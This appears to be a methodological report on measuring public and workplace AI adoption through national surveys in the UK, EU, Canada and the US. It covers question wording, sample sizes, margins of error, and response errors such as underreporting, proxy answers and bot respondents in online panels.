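The UK no longer takes part in the EU survey. It has two official surveys of adults that include questions about AI, and their results come out sooner than the EU survey's.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first ran its Public Engagement Survey from November 2025 to March 2026. It wrote to 83,694 addresses drawn at random from the Royal Mail's list and invited up to four adults at each to answer online or on paper. A quarter of the households replied. DSIT (2026) dropped 1,477 responses in quality checks, which left 30,698. It found that 59 percent of adults had used generative AI in the last three months. The rate was 69 percent in London and 51 percent in North East England.

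DSIT asked about several types of AI rather than directly about "generative AI". It counted as users anyone who had used at least one of three types: AI that writes or speaks in reply to prompts, AI that makes or edits images, video or music, and workplace systems that act on their own. Fifty-six percent had used the first type, and including the other two raised the total by only three points.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about AI in its Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, which runs about once a month and rotates its topics. In June 2026, 33 percent of adults in Great Britain said they had not knowingly used AI in the past 12 months, according to the ONS, which implies about 67 percent had. This is not comparable with DSIT's 59 percent, because the ONS asked about a period four times as long and showed respondents a definition that covered voice assistants, product recommendations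 and phones that unlock by face recognition.

| | EU ICT survey | DSIT survey | ONS survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | About 330,000 | 30,698 | 3,510 |
| Fieldwork | Mostly April–June 2025 | 18 November 2025 – 31 March 2026 | 3–28 June 2026 |
| Results | 16 December 2025 | 16 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
| Delay after fieldwork | Over 5 months | 15 weeks | 19 days |
| What counts as use | Generative AI, last 3 months | Generative AI, last 3 months | Any AI, knowingly, last 12 months |
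| Asks how often | No | Yes | No |

The ONS needs only 19 days partly because its sample is small and partly because it draws on people who have already answered one of its surveys, so it doesn't have to find them again. The 40 percent response rate is a share of these people, and the equivalent rate for the whole public would be well below that. People who keep answering surveys may also differ from others in how readily they adopt new technology. The 3,510 responses were too few to give reliable estimates for small groups, so the ONS pooled answers from May and June for its breakdowns by personal characteristics.

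A monthly survey produces a monthly series only if it includes the question every month. In August 2025 the ONS asked whether AI would benefit people, but it did not ask again until June 2026. It also used four versions of the definition it shows respondents between November 2023 and August 2025, so small changes in the results over that period are hard to interpret.

The cost of asking about AI depends mostly on the survey's design. DSIT had to send at least two letters to most of its 83,694 addresses, though the same questionnaire also covers broadband and government services. The EU's three AI questions are cheap by comparison, because the countries have to run the survey anyway. If the questions take each respondent a minute, people across the EU spend about 5,500 hours answering them. The bigger drawback is that they leave less room for other topics.

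An office that has a good ICT survey should put its main AI questions there, because no quick survey will match it for comparing countries or small groups. It should also repeat one of those questions, word for word, in a faster survey to track changes between rounds of the ICT survey.

### Why people don't use AI

In the EU in 2025, 64 percent of people who didn't use generative AI said the main reason was that they had no need for it. Another 14 percent weren't sure how to use it, 9 percent didn't know such tools existed and 7 percent were worried about privacy or security.

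In Britain, DSIT found that 44 percent of non-users preferred to do things without AI, 33 percent were worried about privacy or security, 32 percent felt they didn't know enough about AI and 31 percent feared it might not be accurate. The privacy figure is almost five times the EU one, but the two aren't directly comparable, because DSIT let people choose several reasons and the EU question asks for the main one. The British figure therefore includes people for whom privacy is a secondary concern.

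Latvia's figures on reasons for not using AI need converting before they can be compared with the others. The release gives 27.4 percent for lack of need, 7.2 percent for lack of knowledge or skills and 1.3 percent for privacy. These are shares of all internet users, though they look like shares of non-users. The sum of all the reasons shows this, since it is about 40 percent and non-users are 41.8 percent of internet users. Dividing by 41.8 percent gives 66 percent of non-users for lack of need and 17 percent for lack of skills, close to the EU results.

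Both surveys omit questions for some of the people whose answers are most needed. Norway's questionnaire skips the AI questions for anyone who hasn't been online in three months. DSIT left the question on reasons for non-use out of its paper version, so it has no answers to that question from 14 percent of the non-users it identified, who probably include many of the oldest and least confident people.

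The answer "no need" describes how people saw AI when they were interviewed, and is a poor guide to whether they will use it next year. In Latvia, the share of internet users who did not use AI fell from 64.9 to 41.8 percent in one year, so on balance more than a third of non-users took it up. If most of them gave the same reason in 2025 as other Europeans, many people who saw no need for AI found one within months. Some may not have known what the tools could do. A ministry that treats "no need" as a settled preference might therefore be wrong to conclude that training would reach only the 23 percent who lack skills or awareness.

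### What three questions leave out

The EU questions are good for showing who uses AI, because the sample is large and includes each person's age, education and country. They are much weaker on how heavily people use it. Someone who made one birthday card with an image generator counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day. ITU (2025) lists frequency of use among its five priorities for household surveys, but the EU questionnaire doesn't ask about it. DSIT does, and found that 75 percent of users used generative AI at least weekly and 35 percent at least daily, or about 44 and 21 percent of all adults. The headline figure of 59 percent therefore includes many people who use AI only occasionally.

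DSIT also asked what people did with it. Among users, 58 percent wrote or edited documents, 16 percent sought help with legal or financial issues, and 10 percent sought help with emotional or relationship issues. The EU's three purpose categories don't identify any of these uses separately.

The other large gap is information about AI use at work. The EU survey shows that 15.1 percent of people used AI for work, but not which tasks they used it for or whether it saved them time. A monthly European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries collects this information. According to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026), the survey found that the share of workers using AI rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, and users estimated that they saved a median of three hours a week. An ICT survey could add a question on time saved, but interpreting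 the answers would also require each person's job and hours, which employment surveys already collect.

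## Adding AI questions to labour force and time-use surveys

A statistical office that adds AI questions to its labour force survey can compare the answers with each person's job status, occupation, industry, hours and often pay, which few ICT surveys allow. Most labour force surveys also run every month and interview the same households more than once. In the US Current Population Survey (CPS), a household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four. If someone starts using AI during the break, researchers can see whether their hours or pay also changed.

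Adding AI questions to a labour force survey lengthens the interview that produces the unemployment rate, a statistic governments can't risk damaging. Canada has accepted the longer interview, but the United States has so far kept AI questions out of its monthly Current Population Survey (CPS).

### Who uses AI at work in Canada

The figures in Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) come from the Canadian Survey on Working Conditions, a new survey of employed people aged 15 to 69 in the ten provinces. Respondents were given a list of nine technologies and selected any they had used in their main job or business in the past 12 months. One item was generative AI tools, with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as examples.

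| Interviews | Used generative AI at work | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September – 18 October 2024 | 16.6% | 15.3–18.0% |
| 16 December 2024 – 17 January 2025 | 20.1% | 18.5–21.6% |
| 17 March – 17 April 2025 | 22.6% | 21.1–24.1% |
| 23 June – 18 July 2025 | 29.5% | 27.5–31.2% |

The rise of nearly 13 points in nine months is far too large to be due to chance. The 2.5-point rise from the second wave to the third is less certain, because its margin of error is about 2.2 points. More than half of the total increase came after the third wave.

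Each wave was too small for detailed breakdowns, so Statistics Canada averaged all four, which gave 22.1 percent. That average was seven points out of date by the last wave, and most of the breakdowns for individual occupations and industries were probably out of date too.

Information on people's jobs helps explain why AI use differs between age groups. In the EU's ICT survey, people aged 16 to 24 had the highest rate of generative AI use. In Canada, the same age group had the lowest rate of AI use at work, at 10 percent, compared with 27 percent of workers aged 25 to 54. When Statistics Canada used a regression to compare workers who were alike in industry, occupation, education and other respects, the gap between these two age groups was no longer statistically significant. Young Canadians use less AI at work mainly because more of them have jobs where few people of any age use it.

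Before adjustment, 22 percent of both men and women used generative AI, but men are overrepresented in some industries and occupations with little AI use. Within health care and social assistance, 21 percent of men and 13 percent of women used it. After adjustment, men's odds of using it (the share who use it divided by the share who don't) were 1.15 times women's. That would raise a rate of 22 percent to about 24.5 percent, a small difference.

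Workers were also nearly twice as likely to report using generative AI (22 percent) as businesses were to report using any AI (12 percent). Statistics Canada suggests that some workers adopt these tools without waiting for their employer. That is plausible, though weighting the businesses by size would probably narrow the gap.

### The Labour Force Survey supplement

Statistics Canada asked about AI again in March 2026, in a supplement to its monthly Labour Force Survey. *The Weekly Review, July 27 to 31, 2026* (2026) reports that 35.9 percent of workers had used generative AI in their main job or business in the previous 12 months. Another 5.7 percent had used only other AI or automation technologies, for a total of 41.6 percent.

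The rates by industry come from MobileSyrup's *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI*, and the rates by occupation come from Roach's *Putting AI to work* (2026).

| Group | Working conditions survey, 2024–25 average | Supplement, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 22% | 36% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 52% | 66% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 38% | 59% |
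| Educational services | 42% | 53% |
| Agriculture | 6% | 18% |
| Accommodation and food services | 5% | 16% |
| Managers | 38% | 75% |
| Trades, transport and equipment operators | 5% | 15% |

The two columns do not form a single series, because the surveys listed different technologies and, in the supplement, one household member may answer for others without knowing that they use AI. Measured from the last wave of the earlier survey, growth appears to slow from about 1.4 points a month to 0.8, but users missed in this way would make growth look slower than it was. Missed users do not easily explain why the rate for managers doubled while the rate for all workers rose by about three fifths. Some of the change is certainly growth, but nobody can say how much until one of the two surveys runs again in the same form.

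Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* also breaks down the rate of use by how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. The rate was 53.8 percent in jobs such as doctor and engineer, where AI could do a lot but is more likely to assist people than to replace them, and 14.2 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, such as the skilled trades. Within the first group, workers aged 25 to 54 still had a much higher rate than those aged 15 to 24, at 56.9 against 39.1 percent. This doesn't contradict the regression, which also controlled for education and the skill level of each job.

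### The September 2026 questions

The supplement ran again in September 2026 as *Labour Market Indicators*, and Statistics Canada published the questionnaire (Statistics Canada, 2026). The first question is which household member will answer for everyone. Seven questions on AI follow, some of which the software skips depending on earlier answers.

| | Question | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Awareness of generative AI tools | Aware, with a good, partial or poor understanding of their use; never heard of them |
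| 2 | Familiarity with how the tools could apply to the person's current work | Four levels, from none to very familiar; or familiar, but the tools don't apply to the job |
| 3 | Technologies used in the main job in the last 12 months | Generative AI, natural language processing, voice recognition, machine learning, other, none |
| 4 | How often the person currently uses generative AI in the job | Daily; a few times a week, a month or a year |
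| 5 | The share of tasks for which they currently use it | Almost all, most, some, almost none |
| 6 | How often they use it outside work | As in question 4, or never |
| 7 | Reasons for not using it in the job | Eleven, including lack of access, skills or training, company policy and no applicability |

The first question measures awareness, one of the ITU's five priority indicators, and also has people rate their own understanding. In March, 93.4 percent said they were aware of the tools, so only the self-rating still distinguishes much between workers. Statistics Canada could probably drop the question soon and use the time for something else.

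Question 2 is more informative. MobileSyrup reported that, among workers who knew of the tools in March, 37.4 percent said they were familiar with them but that the tools did not apply to their work. Only 11.1 percent said they were not familiar with how to apply them. However, only people who call themselves familiar with the tools can answer that they don't apply. A cook who has never looked into AI and assumes it is useless in a kitchen has to choose between two answers that are each partly true.

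Question 3 provides the headline rate. Its categories overlap, like those on the US Census Bureau's draft list for firms, but generative AI has its own box and the total counts each person once. Help text matters because many people would not otherwise recognize autocomplete, language checking and translation as natural language processing. Statistics Canada gave these examples in the earlier survey.

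Questions 4 and 5 fill a gap that Statistics Canada had acknowledged in the working conditions survey, which did not measure how often or how intensively people used AI. In March, 24.9 percent of users said they used generative AI for almost no tasks, and 63.5 percent for some. Roach reported that 8.0 percent used it for most tasks and 3.6 percent for practically everything. These groups make up 9, 23, 3 and 1 percent of all workers. A newspaper could accurately report either that more than a third of Canadian workers use generative AI or that 4 percent use it for most of their work.

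Question 4 has no "never" option, though question 6 does, and adding one would be easy. Question 3 covers the last 12 months but question 4 covers current use, so someone who tried a chatbot at work last October and gave it up can't answer question 4 accurately. They will probably choose "a few times a year", and the office will count them as a current user.

Question 6 shows whether the people who use AI at home are the same ones who use it at work, which a survey of employers or of work alone cannot show. Question 7 separates obstacles that an employer controls, such as access, training and policy, from a worker's own lack of interest. In March, 56.0 percent of non-users said the tools did not apply to their job, 21.6 percent had no interest, and 9.8 percent had security, privacy, environmental or ethical concerns. The EU's question for non-users has no comparable items on the workplace.

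### The risk to the unemployment rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which runs the CPS with the Census Bureau, has less room for extra questions than it once did. According to BLS's 2026 report to Congress on modernizing the survey, the sample is 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population has since grown by 61 percent. Fewer of those households now respond, so each respondent represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago.

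A net change of fewer than 50 answers can move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. The labour force has about 170 million people, so 0.1 point is about 170,000 people, or about 49 respondents if each represents 3,500 people.

Statistical offices normally ask supplementary questions after the regular ones, so that the new questions can't affect that month's answers about jobs. But a long block of AI questions could still annoy people enough that they refuse the next interview. If 500 members of the labour force refused, and 70 of them were unemployed rather than the 20 or so expected in a group that size, the published unemployment rate would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. That fall would look like an improvement in the economy.

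Changes to the core questionnaire carry a larger risk, so BLS handles them more cautiously. Before its last major redesign, in 1994, it ran the old and new versions side by side for 18 months, with 12,000 households in the parallel survey. It now wants to let people answer online and proposes another parallel survey of about 18 months, with 45,000 households a month. The plan would cost about $60 million a year. BLS mentions AI as a subject for the CPS, but in connection with a larger redesign in the years ahead. New core questions on AI would coincide with the move online, when the agency needs the rest of the survey to stay the same.

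Supplements also have little room for new questions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency for telecommunications policy, sponsors a CPS supplement on internet use. The draft for November 2025, published by NTIA (2025), had a question on digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri but none on generative AI. It also dropped four questions from the previous version, according to Marx (2025), *NTIA Releases Proposed Questions for 2025 Internet Use Survey*. At least four of the 14 public comments requested questions on AI. NTIA replied that the information would be valuable but that it could not add any questions, because response rates were falling and the Census Bureau wanted shorter interviews. NTIA later proposed a revised survey on 9 September 2026 and took comments until 9 November, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *NTIA* (2026).

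### The Census Bureau's pulse survey

The Census Bureau has asked workers about AI in the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS), which is separate from the survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, so the questions can't affect that rate. HTOPS runs every two months and is designed to produce figures quickly. The Bureau planned to start further rounds with revised questionnaires around 1 July, 2 September and 28 October 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026).

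In March 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks. About 55 percent had used it for at least one, according to *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. The most common tasks were searching for information or technical help (37 percent), writing communications or instructions (32 percent), generating ideas (32 percent), and interpreting, translating or summarizing information (31 percent).

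The US figure is about 50 percent higher than Canada's 35.9 percent for the same month, but this gap overstates the difference in AI use at work. The US definition includes machine learning and voice recognition as well as generative AI, so the closer Canadian figure is the 41.6 percent for any AI or automation technology. Reading out 11 tasks also helps people remember their AI use better than a list of technologies does.

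The US total also includes people who had not used AI recently. Of those counted as users, 30 percent had not used it at work in the last week, 46 percent had used it on some days and 24 percent every day. A little under 39 percent of all workers had therefore used AI in the last week, and about 13 percent had used it daily. Among users, men and women were about equally likely to have used it that week, but 30 percent of the men and 17 percent of the women used it daily, a difference that a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

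The Bureau also asked users how many more hours they would have needed without AI, which is harder to report than AI use itself. The bigger limit is that HTOPS covers jobs alongside many other subjects, such as mental health and social connectedness, and does not provide the CPS's monthly record of the same person's employment.

### Three proposals for the long-running surveys

Nine US senators asked the statistical agencies this spring for better data on AI and work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, responded with *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), which drafts questions for two existing surveys, the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) and a long-term study of young people. The shortest set is for the CPS. Respondents would hear a short definition of generative AI that includes product names, then say whether they had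 used it for work in the past month. Those who had would say how often, and whether their employer provided or paid for the tools.

The third question is the most valuable addition because Canada's supplement has nothing like it. It would distinguish adoption by firms from use that employees arrange themselves. The frequency question needs an edit because its last answer, "once or less", includes zero, which contradicts the respondent's earlier report of using AI that month.

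The second proposal is a yearly CPS supplement with 21 questions in seven blocks. The questions cover the kinds of AI tools people use, including agents, the days and time they spend on them, the tasks they use them for, their employer's attitude to AI, and whether AI has replaced other ways of working. One question is about whether the person's immediate team has changed size in the last six months. The answers would be hard to interpret, since a worker may know that a colleague has left but not why. BLS could cut the question on usual weekly hours, because the CPS already records them.

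The third proposal would add AI questions to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which BLS interviews the same people repeatedly over decades. Members of a new group starting in 2027 would report whether they used generative AI for work or school, how often, what their employer or school thought of it, and how they expected it to affect their job prospects. The first round matters most because how a 16-year-old was using AI in 2027 can't be reconstructed reliably from later interviews. The study can't show how AI affects people who are now 45, and useful results on careers are years away.

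### The time diary

BLS also runs the American Time Use Survey, in which an interviewer telephones one person per household and goes through the previous day with them, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The person says what they did, for how long, where and with whom. Most people can reconstruct yesterday fairly well, but few can say accurately how many hours a week they spend on email.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*, each person describes only one day, which the Bureau assigns at random. Each weekday gets 10 percent of the sample, and Saturday and Sunday get 25 percent each. Weekends are two sevenths of the week but half of the diaries, so a weekday diary has to count two and a half times as much as a weekend one. This design is sensible for studying leisure and housework, but for studying AI in the office it means that half of the interviews describe days when most office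 workers are at home.

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) invited comments on a set of AI questions for its American Time Use Survey (*American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions*, 2026). The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes the aims, which are to measure whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how use differs between groups, and how it relates to the time people spend on work, education, housework and leisure. BLS says no other federal survey links AI use to a detailed record of people's activities. Interviews would begin in January 2027 and run for two years.

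The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to clear the questions first. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in July that BLS was still seeking clearance. The comment period ended on 8 September. The Department of Labor normally then submits the request to OMB and allows another 30 days for comments, as in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; American Time Use Survey*. There was no public sign of approval by early December, which leaves little time before a January start.

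The AI questions would form a module, a temporary set of questions at the end of the interview. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff have said that the agency has no budget to expand the survey, but that sponsors can pay for modules. Earlier modules on leave and flexible working ran in 2011, 2017–18 and 2024, according to the Federal Register. The Department of Labor's *ATUS Leave and Job Flexibilities Module* (2023) estimated that the 2024 module would take 4,542 respondents five minutes each, or 379 hours in total.

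The module adds more if its questions refer to the diary day. A diary mainly records a person's main activity, which is seldom using AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will report cooking. If the module only asks whether the person used AI in the past month, researchers can compare the days of AI users and non-users, but they can't tell whether the person used AI on the diary day. Asking "Did you use an AI tool while you were doing that?" after the relevant diary entries would show which activities involved AI, but would lengthen the interview.

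When a time-use survey records only one day per person, researchers can't compare someone's day with AI to the same person's day without it. If AI users spend 40 fewer minutes writing reports than non-users, the cause may be AI or a difference in their jobs.

### How many workers a figure needs

For a complex sample, the margin-of-error formula includes the design effect, *d*, and becomes 1.96 × √(*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With Canada's rate of 36 percent as *p*, an assumed design effect of 1.5, and an *n* of 50,000 workers, roughly the number the CPS reaches in a month, the margin is 0.5 percentage points.

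For a single occupation with 400 workers in the sample, or 0.8 percent of the total, the margin of error is 5.8 points, so the true rate could be between about 30 and 42 percent.

| Workers who answer | Margin on a rate of 36% | Margin on a change between two separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 3,300 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 400 | 5.8 points | 8.1 points |
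| 50 | 16.3 points | 23.0 points |

A national rate that rises by a point a month would be visible in monthly data. In the occupation with 400 workers in the sample, a rise at the same pace would take about eight months to exceed the margin of error. The sample might include only 50 workers under 25 in that occupation, and no ordinary survey can track a group that small. To estimate the occupation's rate to within two points, the office would need 3,300 of its workers, and so more than 400,000 workers in the whole sample.

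A labour force survey can't rank a few hundred detailed occupations by AI use or show whether use among paralegals overtook use among accountants last quarter. Estimates can be imprecise even for broad groups. Statistics Canada estimated AI use among workers in art, culture, recreation and sport at 29.7 percent, with a range from 24.8 to 34.9 percent, even after combining four waves.

Combining survey rounds produces more answers, but the result is an average over the whole period, like Canada's 22.1 percent, rather than an estimate for one date. If the survey interviews the same people repeatedly, the extra answers also improve precision less than answers from new people would.

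The choice of who answers also affects precision. NTIA's supplement asks its questions on online activities of one randomly chosen internet user in each household. If a CPS supplement on AI interviewed one randomly chosen worker per household, who answered only for themselves, the sample of 400 workers in the occupation might fall to 200 and the margin of error might grow to about 8 points. Canada's method includes all the workers in a household but relies on one person's knowledge of the others.

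### Choosing between the options

| Option | Example | What it does best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core questions | Three proposed monthly CPS questions | National trend, month by month, beside jobs and pay | Adds to every interview and puts the unemployment rate at some risk |
| Rotating supplement | Canada, March and September 2026 | Frequency, tasks and reasons, beside jobs and pay | Misses changes between rounds |
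| Separate survey | US pulse survey; Canadian Survey on Working Conditions | Longer or faster questionnaires, with no risk to the unemployment rate | Needs its own sample and has to collect job details again |
| Time diary | American Time Use Survey, planned for 2027 | Time spent on each activity | Few respondents and one day each |

A separate survey designed for the purpose can cover occupations in much more depth. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a national online labour market survey that has included a generative AI module since August 2024. They linked the answers to detailed occupations and tasks, and found that in most of them fewer than half of workers used generative AI. Use also differed a lot among people doing very similar work, which an average for the occupation hides. But the researchers depend on grants, and a statistical office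 can more easily promise to ask the same questions in ten years' time.

For most offices, the rotating supplement is the best place to start. Each round gives the same national precision as core questions would, and few decisions require monthly figures. If an office later wants a monthly series, one yes-or-no question in the core is enough, worded exactly as in the supplement. The question should first go to a random half of the sample, so that the office can check whether it affects response or the measured unemployment rate. Time diaries make sense only for offices that already run them, because no office would start one for AI alone.

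## Checking whether people's answers are accurate

A survey of 50,000 workers can estimate AI use to within half a percentage point of the figure a survey of all workers would give, and still be ten points from the true rate if many users deny using AI. A larger sample would not correct this error.

### What wrong answers do to a percentage

Misclassification means that a survey counts a user as a non-user, or the reverse. Suppose 60 percent of adults use AI, 15 percent of users deny it, and 3 percent of non-users claim to use it. A year later the same people use AI, but only 5 percent of users still deny it.

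| Among 1,000 adults | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True users | 600 | 600 |
| Users who say yes | 510 | 570 |
| Non-users who say yes | 12 | 12 |
| Rate the survey shows | 52% | 58% |

The survey shows a rise of six points although nobody has started using AI.

In general, if *p* is the true rate, *a* the share of users who deny use and *b* the share of non-users who claim it, the measured rate is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. Each extra point of true use therefore adds only 1 − *a* − *b* points to the measured rate, or 0.82 in the first year. An office that knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting *b* from the measured rate and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b*, which turns 52.2 percent back into 60. But if the office applies the first year's error rates to the second year's answers, it gets 67 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 58.

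The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is an online survey that academic economists run every quarter with about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. Its main question on work is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share of workers who said yes rose from 31.0 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). If the share of AI users who denied using it fell from 15 to 5 percent over that time, and no non-users claimed use, the true rate rose from about 36 to 48 percent. About three of the 14 points of reported growth would then come from the fall in denial.

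### Errors in what people report

People who use AI without recognising it lower the measured rate in any survey that asks about AI in general. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, a Gallup poll found that 99 percent of Americans used products containing AI, such as navigation apps and virtual assistants. No survey that asks people whether they use AI, without naming products, finds a rate close to that. If the office wants to measure only conscious use, these people are correct to answer no.

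A related error arises when a survey first asks whether people have heard of generative AI, then asks only those who have whether they use it. The RPS did this until August 2025, when its researchers randomly assigned some respondents to the old order and asked the rest about use straight away. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 79.6 percent of the first group said they had heard of generative AI, against 88.4 percent of the second. Among those who said they had, about the same share used it in both groups, so the old order had missed users as well as non-users. Some people may have said "no" to avoid further questions.

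The researchers reweighted their 2024 results to match, which raised the rates by five to six percentage points. The estimate of use in late 2024 went from nearly 40 percent of adults in an earlier version of the paper to 45 percent in the published one. Canada's supplement also asks about awareness first. If Statistics Canada lets people who say they have never heard of the tools skip the remaining questions, it should test the question order in the same way.

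People also lower the reported rate by hiding their AI use, at least where they feel ashamed of it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and the rate for peers was about 30 points higher. The broadcaster KQED pointed out that students may be underreporting their own use, overestimating other people's, or both, so the 30-point gap is closer to an upper limit on underreporting than to an estimate of it. Students also have a particular reason to hide AI use, since it can look like cheating.

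Workers may now overstate their use of AI rather than hide it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, suggests that employees and managers were reluctant to admit using AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, when companies were worried about security, and that senior managers may now feel pressure to report using it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that workers might overreport because their employers want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that context matters. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect among workers. A shift from underreporting to overreporting would inflate measured growth in AI use every year until the shift ended.

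Forgetting lowers the measured rate of AI use, mostly because people who used AI once or twice several months ago don't report it. People also misdate events, remembering something from 14 months ago as having happened within the year, which raises the rate. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out. A short reference period limits forgetting, because people seldom forget what they did last week, but it makes misdating worse in relative terms, since an error of only a few days can move an event into the period.

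Proxy response, where one member of a household answers for the others, as in Canada's labour force supplement, probably lowers the measured rate too. If half of the answers came from proxies, and proxies missed a fifth of the users they answered for, a true rate of 40 percent would appear as 36 percent. Comparing self-reported answers with proxy answers would not show how large the error is, because people who are at home to answer tend to have different kinds of jobs from those who are not. To measure the error, the statistical office would have to choose at random who answers.

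### Errors from who answers, and how

Survey mode (online, telephone or face to face) affects who takes part and what they say. Online surveys miss people who are offline, nearly all of whom don't use AI, which raises the measured rate of AI use. People also find it easier to admit using AI on a web page than to an interviewer, so telephone and face-to-face surveys may record less use. Published surveys that differ in mode usually differ in wording and date as well, so comparing them cannot show how large the effect of mode is.

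Nonresponse bias equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between the rate among those who did and the rate among those who did not. If that difference were ten percentage points, the error would be a little over three points in the Current Population Survey (CPS), where roughly two thirds of households respond. It would have been more than eight points in the UK's Labour Force Survey in 2023, when the response rate fell to about 17 percent. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended that survey's headline figures in October of that year.

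The difference in response rates between AI users and non-users is unknown, but graduates were overrepresented among respondents in Norway, which suggests that AI users respond more readily. Weighting by education corrects only part of any resulting bias.

A newer problem for online panels that pay volunteers is that software may be answering the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. The RPS recruits through Qualtrics, a survey company whose panel has about 15 million members. Qualtrics charges $5.50 per completed survey and gives the respondent 30 to 50 percent of that. Its staff usually remove about 10 percent of responses as suspicious, and the researchers remove fewer than ten more per round because a free-text answer looks as if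 a bot wrote it. That low count is only mildly reassuring, since the free-text check would miss bots that write convincingly.

This error can raise or lower the measured rate, depending on how the software answers. If 5 percent of a sample were bots and 80 percent of them answered that they use AI, a true rate of 36 percent would appear as 38. If they all answered no, to finish sooner, it would appear as 34. An official survey that draws addresses at random and sends each a personal code is much harder for bots to enter, but a code doesn't stop an invited person from letting a chatbot fill in the form.

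### Why US surveys of workers disagree

The best-known US figures for AI use at work range from 21 to 55 percent. The table compares the latest figures dated within a few months of each other. Jonathan Hartley and other academics run a survey much like the RPS.

| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Any use | In a typical or the last week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 2025 | At least some of the person's work done with AI | 21% | – | – |
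| Federal Reserve household survey | Oct. 2025 | Generative AI in the last month, not counting AI results in search engines | 25% | – | – |
| Hartley and colleagues | Dec. 2025 | Generative AI at work | 36% | – | 12% |
| RPS | Nov. 2025 | Generative AI for the job, no period stated | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Gallup | Feb. 2026 | AI, at least a few times a year | 50% | 28% (a few times a week or more) | 13% |
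| Census pulse survey | Mar. 2026 | AI, ever, for any of 11 tasks | 55% | 38% | 13% |

The four surveys that report daily use all estimate it at 12 or 13 percent. Their estimates differ for occasional use, because a change in wording can easily affect whether occasional users say yes. People who use AI every day will say yes to almost any version of the question.

The gap between the surveys at the two ends of the table also shrinks when their reference periods match. For use in the last week, the pulse survey's rate is 38 percent, and the RPS's was 35 percent four months earlier. The overall RPS rate rose from 40.7 to 43.4 percent in the following quarter, and if weekly use rose similarly, it would have reached about 37.5 percent by February 2026. The two rates are closer than one would expect, given the Census Bureau's broader definition of AI.

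Sources cite two different sets of Gallup figures for AI use at work. Goldschlag lists the share of workers using AI at work as 12 percent in 2024 and 19 percent in 2025. But Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) puts Gallup's rate at 21 percent in mid-2023 and 50 percent in February 2026. The lower series must therefore be a narrower measure, almost certainly the share using AI a few times a week or more, which had reached 28 percent. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) gives Gallup's answer options, which run from "daily" through "a few times a year" to "never". Some people Gallup counts as users would probably say no if simply asked whether they use AI for their job.

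Pew's figure is low partly because its question is stricter and doesn't count workers who barely use AI. In Canada, a quarter of users were in that group. Removing the same share of the RPS's users in August 2025 would lower its rate from 37 to 28 percent, still seven points above Pew's.

The Federal Reserve's figure is the hardest to explain, because the Federal Reserve copied its question from the RPS. Its *Employment and Job Quality* reports that a quarter of workers had used generative AI in their job in the prior month. Interviews took place in October 2025, according to the fact sheet for the *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*. A month later, 35 percent of workers in the RPS had used it in the last week, so the reference period cannot explain the gap. Age cannot explain it either. The RPS stops at 64 and the Federal Reserve's survey does not, but even among workers aged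 30 to 44, who had the highest rate in the Federal Reserve's survey, only 31 percent had used it.

That leaves two explanations. The first is that the Federal Reserve told people not to count AI results in search engines and the RPS does not, so someone who reads the AI summary above a list of search results at work might say yes to the RPS and no to the Federal Reserve. The second is that the surveys recruit people differently. The Federal Reserve and Pew recruit their online panels from random addresses, while the RPS uses volunteers. Hartley and colleagues drew their respondents at random, but from a market research panel whose members had also volunteered.

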